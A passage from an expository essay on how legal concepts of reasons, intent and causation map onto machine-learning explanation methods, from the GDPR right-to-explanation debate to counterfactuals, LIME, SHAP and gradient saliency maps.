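# How law's concepts of reasons, intent and causation were translated into machine learning, and what that did to AI accountability rules, 2016 to 2026

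## What law means by reasons, intent and causation, and what a trained model can report

Translating legal concepts into machine learning means restating the ideas courts use to hold people to account, above all reasons, intent and causation, as quantities a computer can calculate or procedures it can carry out. Lawyers and machine learning researchers began serious work on this between 2016 and 2020, as banks, employers and public authorities handed more decisions about people to statistical models. The models of that period produced a number, without the explanation an official could give when asked why.

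Researchers responded with methods that score how much each input contributed to an output, or that find the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Legislators and regulators were writing accountability rules in the same years, and some drew on these methods. The rules' weaknesses could be due to bad translation of the legal concepts, but also to cost, trade secrecy and political compromise, and some translations worked. The same concepts have since come up again in arguments over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

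### Reasons

In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce decided to restore a citizenship question to the national census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The lawsuit that followed produced more than 12,000 pages of internal material and ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The material showed that the Secretary had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale", and first tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office. The Justice Department showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General himself. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason seemed contrived,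 and sent the matter back. But it also found the decision reasonable on the evidence and did not hold it invalid in substance.

So a decision can be defensible even if the account of how it was made is false. Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, distinguish explanation from justification. An explanation gives the factors the decider took into account, the weight of each, and how they led to the result. A justification also shows that the decision meets the law's criteria: the decider had the authority, left out forbidden factors, followed the required procedure and stayed within the bounds of the reasonable. On their account, an explanation is necessary for a legal justification but not sufficient. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of how people explain things to each other, uses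 a looser definition, in which a justification tells why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The census memo was a justification in this looser sense, as is any persuasive text that software attaches to a result it reached some other way.

Judges and scholars disagree about how much the difference matters to courts. US judges ordinarily assess an agency on the explanation it gave at the time. They do not reject that explanation because officials also had unspoken motives, and they inquire into the decision-maker's thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, treat the ordinary rule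 as central. They argue that administrative law is concerned with the institution's justifying reasons, not the motives of the official who signed the decision. On this view, a black-box model (one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is complex or secret) could satisfy the law if the reasons supplied with its outputs were good enough. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argued in 2023 that the reasons must be ones the decision-maker actually considered.

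The census case partly supports both sides, but it supports the critics on the more important point, that an institution, like a person, can have a real reason and a made-up one. The judges compared the stated reason with the whole department's priorities, as shown in its records, and found that they didn't match.

Why insist on reasons at all? Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, find four purposes in the legal literature:

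- **Better and more just decisions.** People who expect to defend a decision take more care over it, and steer away from decisions they could not defend.
- **Due process.** Someone who knows why they lost can rebut the grounds, judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble, and put a record before the reviewing body.
- **Human agency.** Giving reasons treats the person affected as someone entitled to them, and the decider as someone who acts on them.
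- **Authority.** People accept a ruling more readily when it comes with grounds, and the grounds guide later cases.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues then ask which of these purposes of giving reasons survive when a model replaces the human, and conclude that only authority does. A model does not slow down or worry about its reputation because it must give reasons, and it produces a prediction rather than a decision. Current tools yield clues that an expert still has to interpret, which helps little with an appeal. Such explanations are good at winning acceptance, deserved or not. The paper cites an experiment in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when an empty justification came with it.

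The argument seems weakest on the quality of decisions. People choose the model and its inputs. US lenders must send reasons to everyone they refuse, so a bank may well drop an input it would rather not name. The paper acknowledges some effect like this on designers and deployers but assumes, without measuring it, that it is small.

Drawing on more than 250 publications in philosophy and psychology, Miller finds that explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without naming the alternative. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A refused borrower who asks why might likewise mean "why refused rather than accepted?", "why me and not my colleague?" or "why now, when you lent to me last year?", and each question needs a different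 answer. People also expect one or two causes rather than all of them, chosen with the listener's knowledge in mind, and find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them. Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes causal attribution, which leaves much of the explaining still to be done.

### Intent

Criminal lawyers divide intent, or *mens rea* (the state of mind an offence requires), into grades. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained them using the example of a man whose messages others take as threats of violence. He acts with purpose if he wants the messages to be threatening, and with knowledge if he is practically certain that others will take them that way. He is reckless if he is aware that others could take them that way and sends them anyway, and negligent if he is unaware of that risk but should have been aware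 of it. Colorado had prosecuted Counterman by asking only how a reasonable person would understand his words, but the Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness.

The plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), also from the U.S. Supreme Court, illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with two drivers. One acts with purpose when he steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The other, fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on. He would prefer a clear road, but he acts with knowledge because he knows he will hit the pedestrian. The opinion takes its wording for recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal legislation. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) quotes that wording, which says a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The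 word "consciously" will be hard to apply to machines.

Prosecutors seldom have direct evidence of what someone was thinking, as the Court remarked in *Counterman*, so judges and juries infer it from what the person did, knew beforehand and wrote. The census judges inferred the Secretary's aims in the same way, from the order of events, the drafting of the Justice Department's letter, and that department's refusal to discuss other ways of getting the data. In each case the inference is about a person at a particular time. Negligence is different because it compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have been aware of. A court could find a company negligent in its use of a model without finding that the software had a state of mind. US discrimination law makes a roughly similar distinction between treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race (disparate treatment)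 and using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification (disparate impact).

### Causation

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the harm would not have occurred. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968), a night watchman with arsenic poisoning died after a London hospital negligently sent him home without adequate treatment. His widow's claim failed because the court found that he would have died even if the hospital had admitted him, so the negligence was not a but-for cause of his death.

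An act can contribute to a harm that would have happened without it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a dealer sold heroin to a man who then died with several drugs in his body. The dealer faced a minimum of twenty years if death "results from" the drug. Two experts called the heroin a contributing factor, but neither could say that the man would have lived without it, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Court gave the example of a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. If his team wins 1 to 0, the win resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5 to 2, nobody would say the win resulted from the home run, although it added to the score. The government wanted a rule that included contributing causes but excluded insubstantial ones, and could not specify how substantial a cause had to be. One expert had testified that death would have been "very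 less likely" without the heroin, and the Court doubted that lower courts could turn such probabilities into a workable rule.

The but-for test excludes some causes that courts recognize. If one man fatally stabs a victim at the moment another fatally shoots him in the head, the victim would have died even if only one of them had acted, yet courts generally hold both men liable. The test also counts remote causes, such as the league's decision to schedule the baseball game, which was a but-for cause of the win. Lawyers therefore require a *legal* or *proximate* cause as well, and often use foreseeability as the limit, asking whether a reasonable person would have expected the kind of harm that followed. Burrage had also asked for a ruling on foreseeability, but the Court decided the case without reaching that question.

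In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove all this beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim, the injured person must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which can be hard. St John's Chambers' *Understanding causation in Clinical Negligence* (2018) describes *Wilsher v Essex*, in which a hospital negligently gave a newborn too much oxygen and the child was left almost blind. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the other four were not the hospital's fault. The claim failed on causation because no one could prove which had caused the injury.

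### What a trained classifier computes

The models in the early debates were mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function *f* that takes a list of features (inputs such as income or number of missed payments) and returns a score *s* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). A lender might read the score as the chance of repayment and approve the loan if *s* is at or above a threshold *t*. Engineers train *f* by having a program adjust the numbers inside it until its scores closely fit the known outcomes of past cases. Ordinary training does not distinguish a feature that causes repayment from one that is only correlated with it.

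In a toy example from Miller, an imaginary system classifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". It has no deeper reason to report. Relying on such a pattern is harmless with spiders but can be dangerous in medicine. Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because such patients were already receiving intensive care. A hospital that treated them less because of the score would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive.

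The but-for test can be run exactly on a classifier. Suppose an applicant with two missed payments scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.65, and running the model again with no missed payments gives 0.71. But for the missed payments, this model would have approved her. Courts can't test causation this directly, since nobody could rerun the birth in *Wilsher*. The result describes only the model, however, and doesn't show whether people who clear their missed payments become better risks. Redundant features also raise the same problem as the stabbing and the shooting. If late rent and a low bank balance are each enough to keep a score under the threshold, correcting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so neither passes the but-for test.

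The function doesn't record why the lender set the threshold at 0.65 rather than 0.60, though that choice may be why the application failed. It also doesn't record why the lender thinks it is fair to count missed payments. And no number in a credit model of this sort represents wanting a result or being aware of a risk. Information about these things has to come from people and their documents.

### Translation

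Translation here means replacing a legal concept with something a computer can carry out, and it starts well before anyone asks for an explanation. COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt presented on 'The Methodenstreit in Machine Learning'* summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt points to the proxies that designers choose to make events, states and goals in the world machine-readable. A designer might replace "creditworthy" with "repaid within 24 months", and everything the model learns afterwards is about the proxy. Attempts to compute reasons, intent or causation make the same sort of substitution, and three questions help in judging them.

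- *Does the computed quantity refer to the same thing as the legal concept?* A feature's percentage share in a score looks like a finding about causes, but in *Burrage* a contributing share was exactly what the Court refused to accept as one.
- *Does it serve the same purpose?* Wasserman Rozen and colleagues trace explanation tools to engineers who needed to find and fix faults in their own systems. A tool can be good at that and of little use to someone preparing an appeal.
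- *Does it hold up when the party giving it has an interest in the outcome?* Lender and refused applicant are opponents, and the lender picks the explanation method. The Commerce Department was in a similar position when it went looking for a rationale, and it took a lawsuit and thousands of internal documents to expose that.

Esposito would object to the assumption behind these questions, that an exact translation is worth having. She argues that legal language is deliberately ambiguous. A judge's reasons allow more than one reasonable interpretation, and people contest a ruling by offering another. A machine's explanation describes a series of formal steps, so people can find an error in a step but have no interpretation to challenge. On her account, machines in legal argument explain "too much, and too precisely", and even a perfect formalisation would lose the room for dispute that the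 original wording allowed.

This is persuasive for standards such as "reasonable", which legislators leave open so that courts can fit them to cases nobody foresaw, but less so where judges want precision. In *Burrage* the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the vaguer "substantial factor" test partly because criminal law needs clarity and certainty. The but-for test it preferred is about as close to a computable rule as legal concepts come. Esposito was also writing in 2021, about software that laid out formal arguments. Language models can now write prose as open to interpretation as a lawyer's, and in 2023 Wasserman Rozen and colleagues were already worried that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave coherent explanations for wrong answers.

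## 2016 to 2018: the European right to explanation and the counterfactual answer

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to take effect in May 2018. Researchers soon disagreed about whether it contained a *right to explanation*, a person's legal claim to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. Both lawyers and machine learning researchers joined the debate, because anyone who thought the right existed had to work out how to explain a model's decisions well enough to satisfy it.

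### The text

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are still allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation responsible (the *controller*) must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

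Articles 13 to 15 require controllers to give people information when collecting data from them, within a month if the data came from someone else, and whenever they ask for it. All three articles use the same words for automated decisions, requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing.

The right to an explanation appears only in recital 71. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble that help courts interpret a regulation but don't create duties themselves. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

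In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi traced the drafting history of the right to explanation. The European Commission's 2012 proposal had no such right. The European Parliament wanted one in the binding text, attached to a right to human assessment. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did so.

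In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" meant assessment by a human. If the recital kept that meaning, the explanation would come from the person who reviewed the decision and would not have to be something a computer can calculate. But the debate that followed was mostly about explaining the machine's decision.

The binding right to explanation disappeared in the political negotiation of the GDPR, and the phrase "logic involved" came from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Both were settled before anyone tried to fit the new explanation methods to the GDPR's text, so bad translation can't explain its gaps.

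### The dispute over "logic"

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told a machine learning audience that the GDPR would effectively create the right, and that fines could reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater. They thought an adequate explanation would at a minimum give "an account of how input features relate to predictions", so that someone could find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans to minority applicants. This standard is already a translation, since it replaces the logic of a decision with a relation between inputs and outputs. They were encouraged that researchers were learning to measure the influence of inputs on a black-box model from outside.

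Their legal argument was thin. Selbst and Powles wrote in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that the first version relied on recital 71 and inserted the word "algorithmic" before "assessment". A later version dropped the recital and relied on Articles 13 and 14.

Wachter and colleagues replied that the right did not exist. They separated *system functionality*, meaning how a system works in general, from the reasons for a *specific decision*. A credit-scoring company can tell people in advance what kinds of data it uses and what a low score might lead to. Only after scoring a particular applicant can it tell her which data it considered in her case and how much weight each item had. The public debate was about this later, personal kind of explanation, and they looked for it in three places:

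- **Article 22.** The article lists its safeguards without an explanation, and a recital cannot add one. Since controllers face fines for breaching duties, the duties have to be explicit.
- **Articles 13 and 14.** Controllers must notify people before any decision exists, so the information can only concern the system in general.
- **Article 15.** People can ask after a decision, which makes this the hardest case for their view. They argued that the wording is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14, that "envisaged" looks to the future, and that member states had mostly read the equivalent right in the 1995 directive narrowly.

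So "logic" meant the general workings of the system, and people had what the paper called a "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles thought this was an overreaction to a weak paper. They took "meaningful", which the GDPR had added to the older phrase, to require information that a person without technical training could understand well enough to use her rights, for example to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. They found support in other language versions of the GDPR, such as the French, which has *informations utiles* (useful information). On this reading, "logic" has no fixed technical content, and a controller may use any form of explanation that gives the person this understanding. They warned that a rigid rule, such as always listing the principal factors, might block useful models that could be explained differently.

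They also challenged the distinction between system and decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so someone who fully understood the model and knew her own data could work out her result even before the controller announced it.

This last argument seems weaker than the rest, because it needs a complete explanation of the model and neither side thought the GDPR required one. A lender could truthfully announce that it considers income, missed payments and length of employment, and a refused applicant would still not know why they were refused. Selbst and Powles would answer that such a notice isn't meaningful, so the two papers disagree mainly about the word "meaningful". I find reading the text by its purpose more persuasive here than a strict textualist would, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't tell what to contest.

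Wachter and colleagues have a stronger argument about recital 71, although Selbst and Powles doubt that a rejected draft proves much, since negotiators rejected many proposals. The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because both find a duty to give some explanation of how the system works.

Edwards and Veale doubted that winning this argument would help many people. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they looked instead to other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure, impact assessments and certification. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) develops the case and treats it as unsettled whether "logic" means an account of the whole model or of one person's result. Edwards and Veale thought it was more feasible to give useful information about a model's logic than most people assumed. They worried that this made an ineffective remedy look like a real one, a problem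 they named the "transparency fallacy".

They compare the right to explanation with consent to data sharing, which became a formality once it depended on privacy policies that hardly anyone reads. Few people use even the ordinary right to see their data, and those who use it well are mainly journalists and insiders. An explanation often comes too late to help the person who gets it. Article 22 also covers only wholly automated decisions, and few important decisions are wholly automated.

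Their strongest point is that bias is usually inadvertent and may show up only across many decisions. A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman illustrates this. White and non-white applicants both had a 95% chance of repaying, and a cautious lender approved people only if the lower end of the model's confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the 500 records, the lender refused all of them, because the model had too few of their records to produce a narrow enough interval. The lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that the estimate was too uncertain, and she might never suspect that the rule had excluded her whole group.

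### What the authorities settled

The EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued draft guidelines in October 2017 and a final version in 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The draft, as quoted by Selbst and Powles, required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The authorities asked for less on "logic" than many had hoped. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was updated to take in the final guidelines, quotes the main passages. Controllers should find simple ways to give "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision", but need not disclose the full algorithm. Article 15 calls for information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular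 decision". This general information should include the factors considered and their weight "on an aggregate level", and should help people challenge a decision.

Those demands fit together badly. An applicant can learn from aggregate weights that missed payments usually matter, but not whether they mattered in her case. The authorities had tied explanation to contesting decisions, as Selbst and Powles wanted, but then asked for the kind of information that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had described. The guidelines were also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on these provisions until 2023 and 2025.

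Engineers still had to turn the guidelines into technical requirements. In *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) read "criteria" as all the features used in a decision, and "rationale" as the way those features combined to produce it. The rationale is more demanding to provide, and for black-box models they suggested techniques that approximate the model's behaviour around a single case. But the guidelines join the two words with "or", so a controller could apparently provide only the criteria.

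### What an explanation has to answer in law

While Europeans argued about the text, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard asked what the law usually wants from an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked mainly at US law and found little consistency in when people must explain themselves. Judges must explain a criminal sentence, for instance, while juries need not explain a verdict. The content was more consistent. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions:

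1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The group argued that people can generally answer these questions about a machine without tracing its internal workings, just as nobody inspects a human decision-maker's neurons. An engineer can run the but-for test on the model without revealing the company's trade secrets, for instance by changing only an applicant's race to see whether the loan decision changes.

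They also proposed a test of faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation matches the process that produced the output. They treated the explanation as a separate, simpler rule that makes a prediction from the same inputs. It is faithful around a given case if its prediction matches the model's there and still matches when the inputs change slightly. Regulators could then measure how often explanations are faithful, and could require faithfulness in some proportion of cases instead of all.

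Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties. A model that works on pixels has no input called "gender", so testing it for sex discrimination would require two faces that differ only in gender. Models can infer race or age from shopping data, and checking for this requires collecting information that a company might prefer not to hold. Litigants often learn which factors matter only after the event, when a human witness can answer a new question but a model may need new training data. Even so, they concluded that AI systems should for now meet roughly the same standard of explanation that the law sets for humans.

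This was a good translation of part of the law. A bank accused of discrimination needs to show which factors drove its decisions, and testing a model may give better evidence of that than asking a loan officer, whose recollection may be wrong or self-serving. The translation works less well for the sentencing judge, whose reasons include an argument that the factors justify the sentence. Varying a model's inputs doesn't produce that argument. In Yeung and Weller's terms, answers to the three questions explain a decision, but someone else has to justify it.

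### How the counterfactual method works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell concentrated on the second question. Two of them had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, but all three now proposed a kind of explanation that controllers could offer anyway, for every automated decision, favourable or not. A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got it with an income of £45,000.

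Finding that change is an optimisation problem. Whereas training adjusts the model, the counterfactual search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant. Let *x* be her actual data, *x′* an altered version, *f* the model and *y′* the score she wanted. The method looks for

arg min over *x′*, max over *λ*:  *λ* · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The squared term is large when the altered applicant misses the desired score, and *d* is large when the altered applicant differs a lot from the real one. The program solves for *x′*, raises *λ* to give the squared term more weight, and repeats until the score is close enough to the desired one. It starts from several random points, which can lead to different answers, and the controller can report more than one.

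Everything then depends on what counts as a small change, since £1,000 of income and one missed payment have no common unit. The paper divides the change in each feature by that feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD), a measure of how much it normally varies. For feature *k*, one takes the median over the population, measures how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances:

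MAD*ₖ* = median over people *j* of | *X*ⱼ,*ₖ* − median(*X**ₖ*) |

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over features *k* of | *x**ₖ* − *x′**ₖ* | / MAD*ₖ*

In an invented example, the median absolute deviation is £8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising income by £12,000 then counts as a distance of 1.5, and clearing two missed payments counts as 2. If either change would secure the loan, the method reports the income change because it is smaller. Adding up absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Using the median keeps a few extreme cases from distorting the scale.

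The authors tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and their race. They asked what changes would have given each student an average predicted grade. At first they used a plain squared distance, and the search assigned students meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. They then ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer result. The table shows three students with below-average predictions.

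| Student | Actual record | Counterfactual, plain squared distance | Counterfactual, MAD-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, Black | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |
| B | GPA 2.4, LSAT 28.5, Black | GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white | GPA 2.4, LSAT 35.8, white |
| C | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, white | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, white |

The plain distance produces grade averages that no student could have, since the usual US maximum is 4. The weighted distance leaves grades unchanged and improves the test score instead. Both columns use the same model and students, so the explanation depends on the measure of distance as well as on the model.

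A second network estimated diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. One woman's explanation was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Another woman's explanation required changes to both her glucose and insulin levels.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images. Researchers already used nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers, by finding changes that people can barely see but that switch the label. The smallest change that switches a photograph's label may therefore explain nothing to a human, and Wachter and colleagues did not yet consider the method reliable for images.

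### Understanding, contesting and altering

The paper gives three aims for an explanation: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time. It claims some success on all three.

As an aid to understanding, a counterfactual gives one fact about the model, roughly a but-for cause of the refusal, and leaves out how the model weighs everything else. The paper accepts this limit in exchange for a statement that people can read and that firms can issue without revealing trade secrets.

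The method best fits the third aim, altering future decisions. An applicant who knows that £45,000 would have been enough can judge whether to reapply after a pay rise. This holds only if the lender keeps the same model, and the authors suggest that lenders could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. The pay rise might also come with a new job and therefore a shorter employment record, which could lower the score again. By 2020, critics had more to say about such hidden assumptions. The authors acknowledge that this third aim also has the least support in the GDPR, where Article 22 instead protects the right to contest a decision.

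How much a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision depends on what went wrong. If the lender recorded an applicant's income as £30,000 when she earns £46,000, the explanation leads her straight to the mistake. Without it, she might have to check thousands of items of data. The authors had this benefit in mind when they described counterfactuals as a guide for auditing one's own records.

If the £30,000 is correct, she learns only that the model applied its rule. She doesn't learn whether £45,000 is a sensible threshold, whether income predicts repayment for people like her, or whether the lender was entitled to use it. An absurd model has counterfactuals too. The paper's own example is someone who trusts people because they are Capricorns. He would not trust them if they had another star sign, but that doesn't show that he should trust Capricorns. The paper says explicitly that such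 statements describe what the decider believes, which "need not reflect reality".

Discrimination is a partial exception. When the closest counterfactual changes a student's race, as it did for students A and B, it is evidence that the model treated that student differently because of race, though a court might still have to consider whether the treatment was justified. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, since student C's came from the same model. A lender could send thousands of refused applicants accurate explanations that never mention race while using a model that depends on it. Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis to find such bias, which is close to what Edwards and Veale had argued.

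## 2016 to 2020: feature attribution and saliency maps, and how they fared when tested

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, but it doesn't rank the factors behind it. Researchers developed *feature attribution* methods to rank them, by giving each feature a number for its share in one output. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images or text that marks the pixels or words the output is most sensitive to.

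Both appear to show what the main factors in a decision were, which is a common question in law. Some researchers had the law in mind. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists satisfying regulatory requirements among the possible uses of explanations, and cites Goodman and Flaxman on the GDPR. But much of the work aimed to find faults in models, and the methods have a better record at that than at giving reasons.

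### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Suppose a classifier has labelled a message "atheism" rather than "Christianity". LIME explains the label in four steps:

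1. It makes thousands of copies of the message, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few words (ten in most of the experiments).

The fitted model *g* is the one that minimises

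sum over copies *z* of  *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f* is the black-box model and *π*(*z*) is the weight for closeness. Each word's coefficient in *g* is its share in the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

Ribeiro and colleagues promised explanations of any classifier that would be faithful near the case being explained. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the case. They also noted that greying out patches of an image can't explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing users the result.

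"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on classifiers trained to use at most ten features for any one case, so the correct features were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is encouraging, but the test models were decision trees and small regressions, which people can read without LIME. Nobody can check LIME this way on the models that need explaining, because the correct features aren't known.

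The debugging results are more impressive. One classifier sorted messages about religion with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion or atheism. It was only 57.3% accurate on newly collected web pages, compared with 69.0% for a version trained on cleaned data. People without machine learning training could usually tell from the explanations which version would do better in the real world.

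In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

An auditor checking whether a bank's model relies on something absurd could use LIME in the same way. An applicant needs more precision, because she wants to know what counted in her own case. LIME's numbers depend on a random sample and on someone's choice of how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users that fitting these explanations introduces its own uncertainty.

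### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods had the same form. Each starts from a base value and adds one number per feature to approximate the model's score. They argued that these numbers should be *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. They called their method SHAP.

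To compute a Shapley value, one adds the features in some order, notes how much the score changes when feature *i* arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With *n* features,

*φᵢ* = sum over sets *S* without *i* of  [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. When *S* is empty, *v*(*S*) is the average score, which is the *baseline*, the reference case or population against which the method measures contributions.

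Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the base value and the features' numbers add up to the model's actual score.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number doesn't fall.

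The theorem applies once someone has decided what it means to leave a feature out. The calculation often treats features as independent, which causes problems when they are correlated. The theorem also doesn't show that a legal reason ought to have these properties.

One of Lundberg and Lee's own examples shows the gap. An imaginary model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. The case considered here is a patient with both symptoms, compared with a baseline of neither.

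| Order of adding symptoms | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1 | +1 |

According to the Shapley values, fever raised this patient's score by 1. But without the fever her score would have been 5 rather than 2, so on the but-for test the fever lowered it by 3. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and that of a patient with no symptoms, whereas the but-for test compares her score with what it would have been without the fever. A court that wanted the but-for answer and received the Shapley value would wrongly conclude that the fever raised her score.

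When Lundberg and Lee asked people online to divide the credit for this score between the symptoms, the answers matched SHAP much more closely than the other methods tested. So a Shapley value may be a fairly good translation of how people share out credit. It also handles redundant causes, such as late rent and a low bank balance, better than the but-for test, because it gives each cause half the credit for the refusal. But the Supreme Court rejected this kind of contributing share in *Burrage*.

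The baseline also affects what SHAP values explain. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.70. The earlier applicant, who scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.65, has SHAP values that add up to −0.08, the gap between her score and the average. The calculation doesn't use the threshold. In Miller's contrastive terms, the SHAP values explain why she scored 0.62 rather than 0.70, but she probably wanted to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her.

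### Gradients and integrated gradients

Attribution methods for images usually started from the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had used to draw saliency maps for individual photographs. For each pixel *xᵢ*, the program computes ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, which is how fast the score *S* for a label would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The map was meant to highlight the areas of the image that distinguish the label.

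Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this goes wrong with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The function rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. If *x* is an applicant's years of residence and approval requires a score of 1, an applicant who has lived in the country for two years has the required score. But the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, because the function is flat there. A reader who treated saliency as the reason for her score would conclude that residence didn't matter, even though she would have scored 0 without it.

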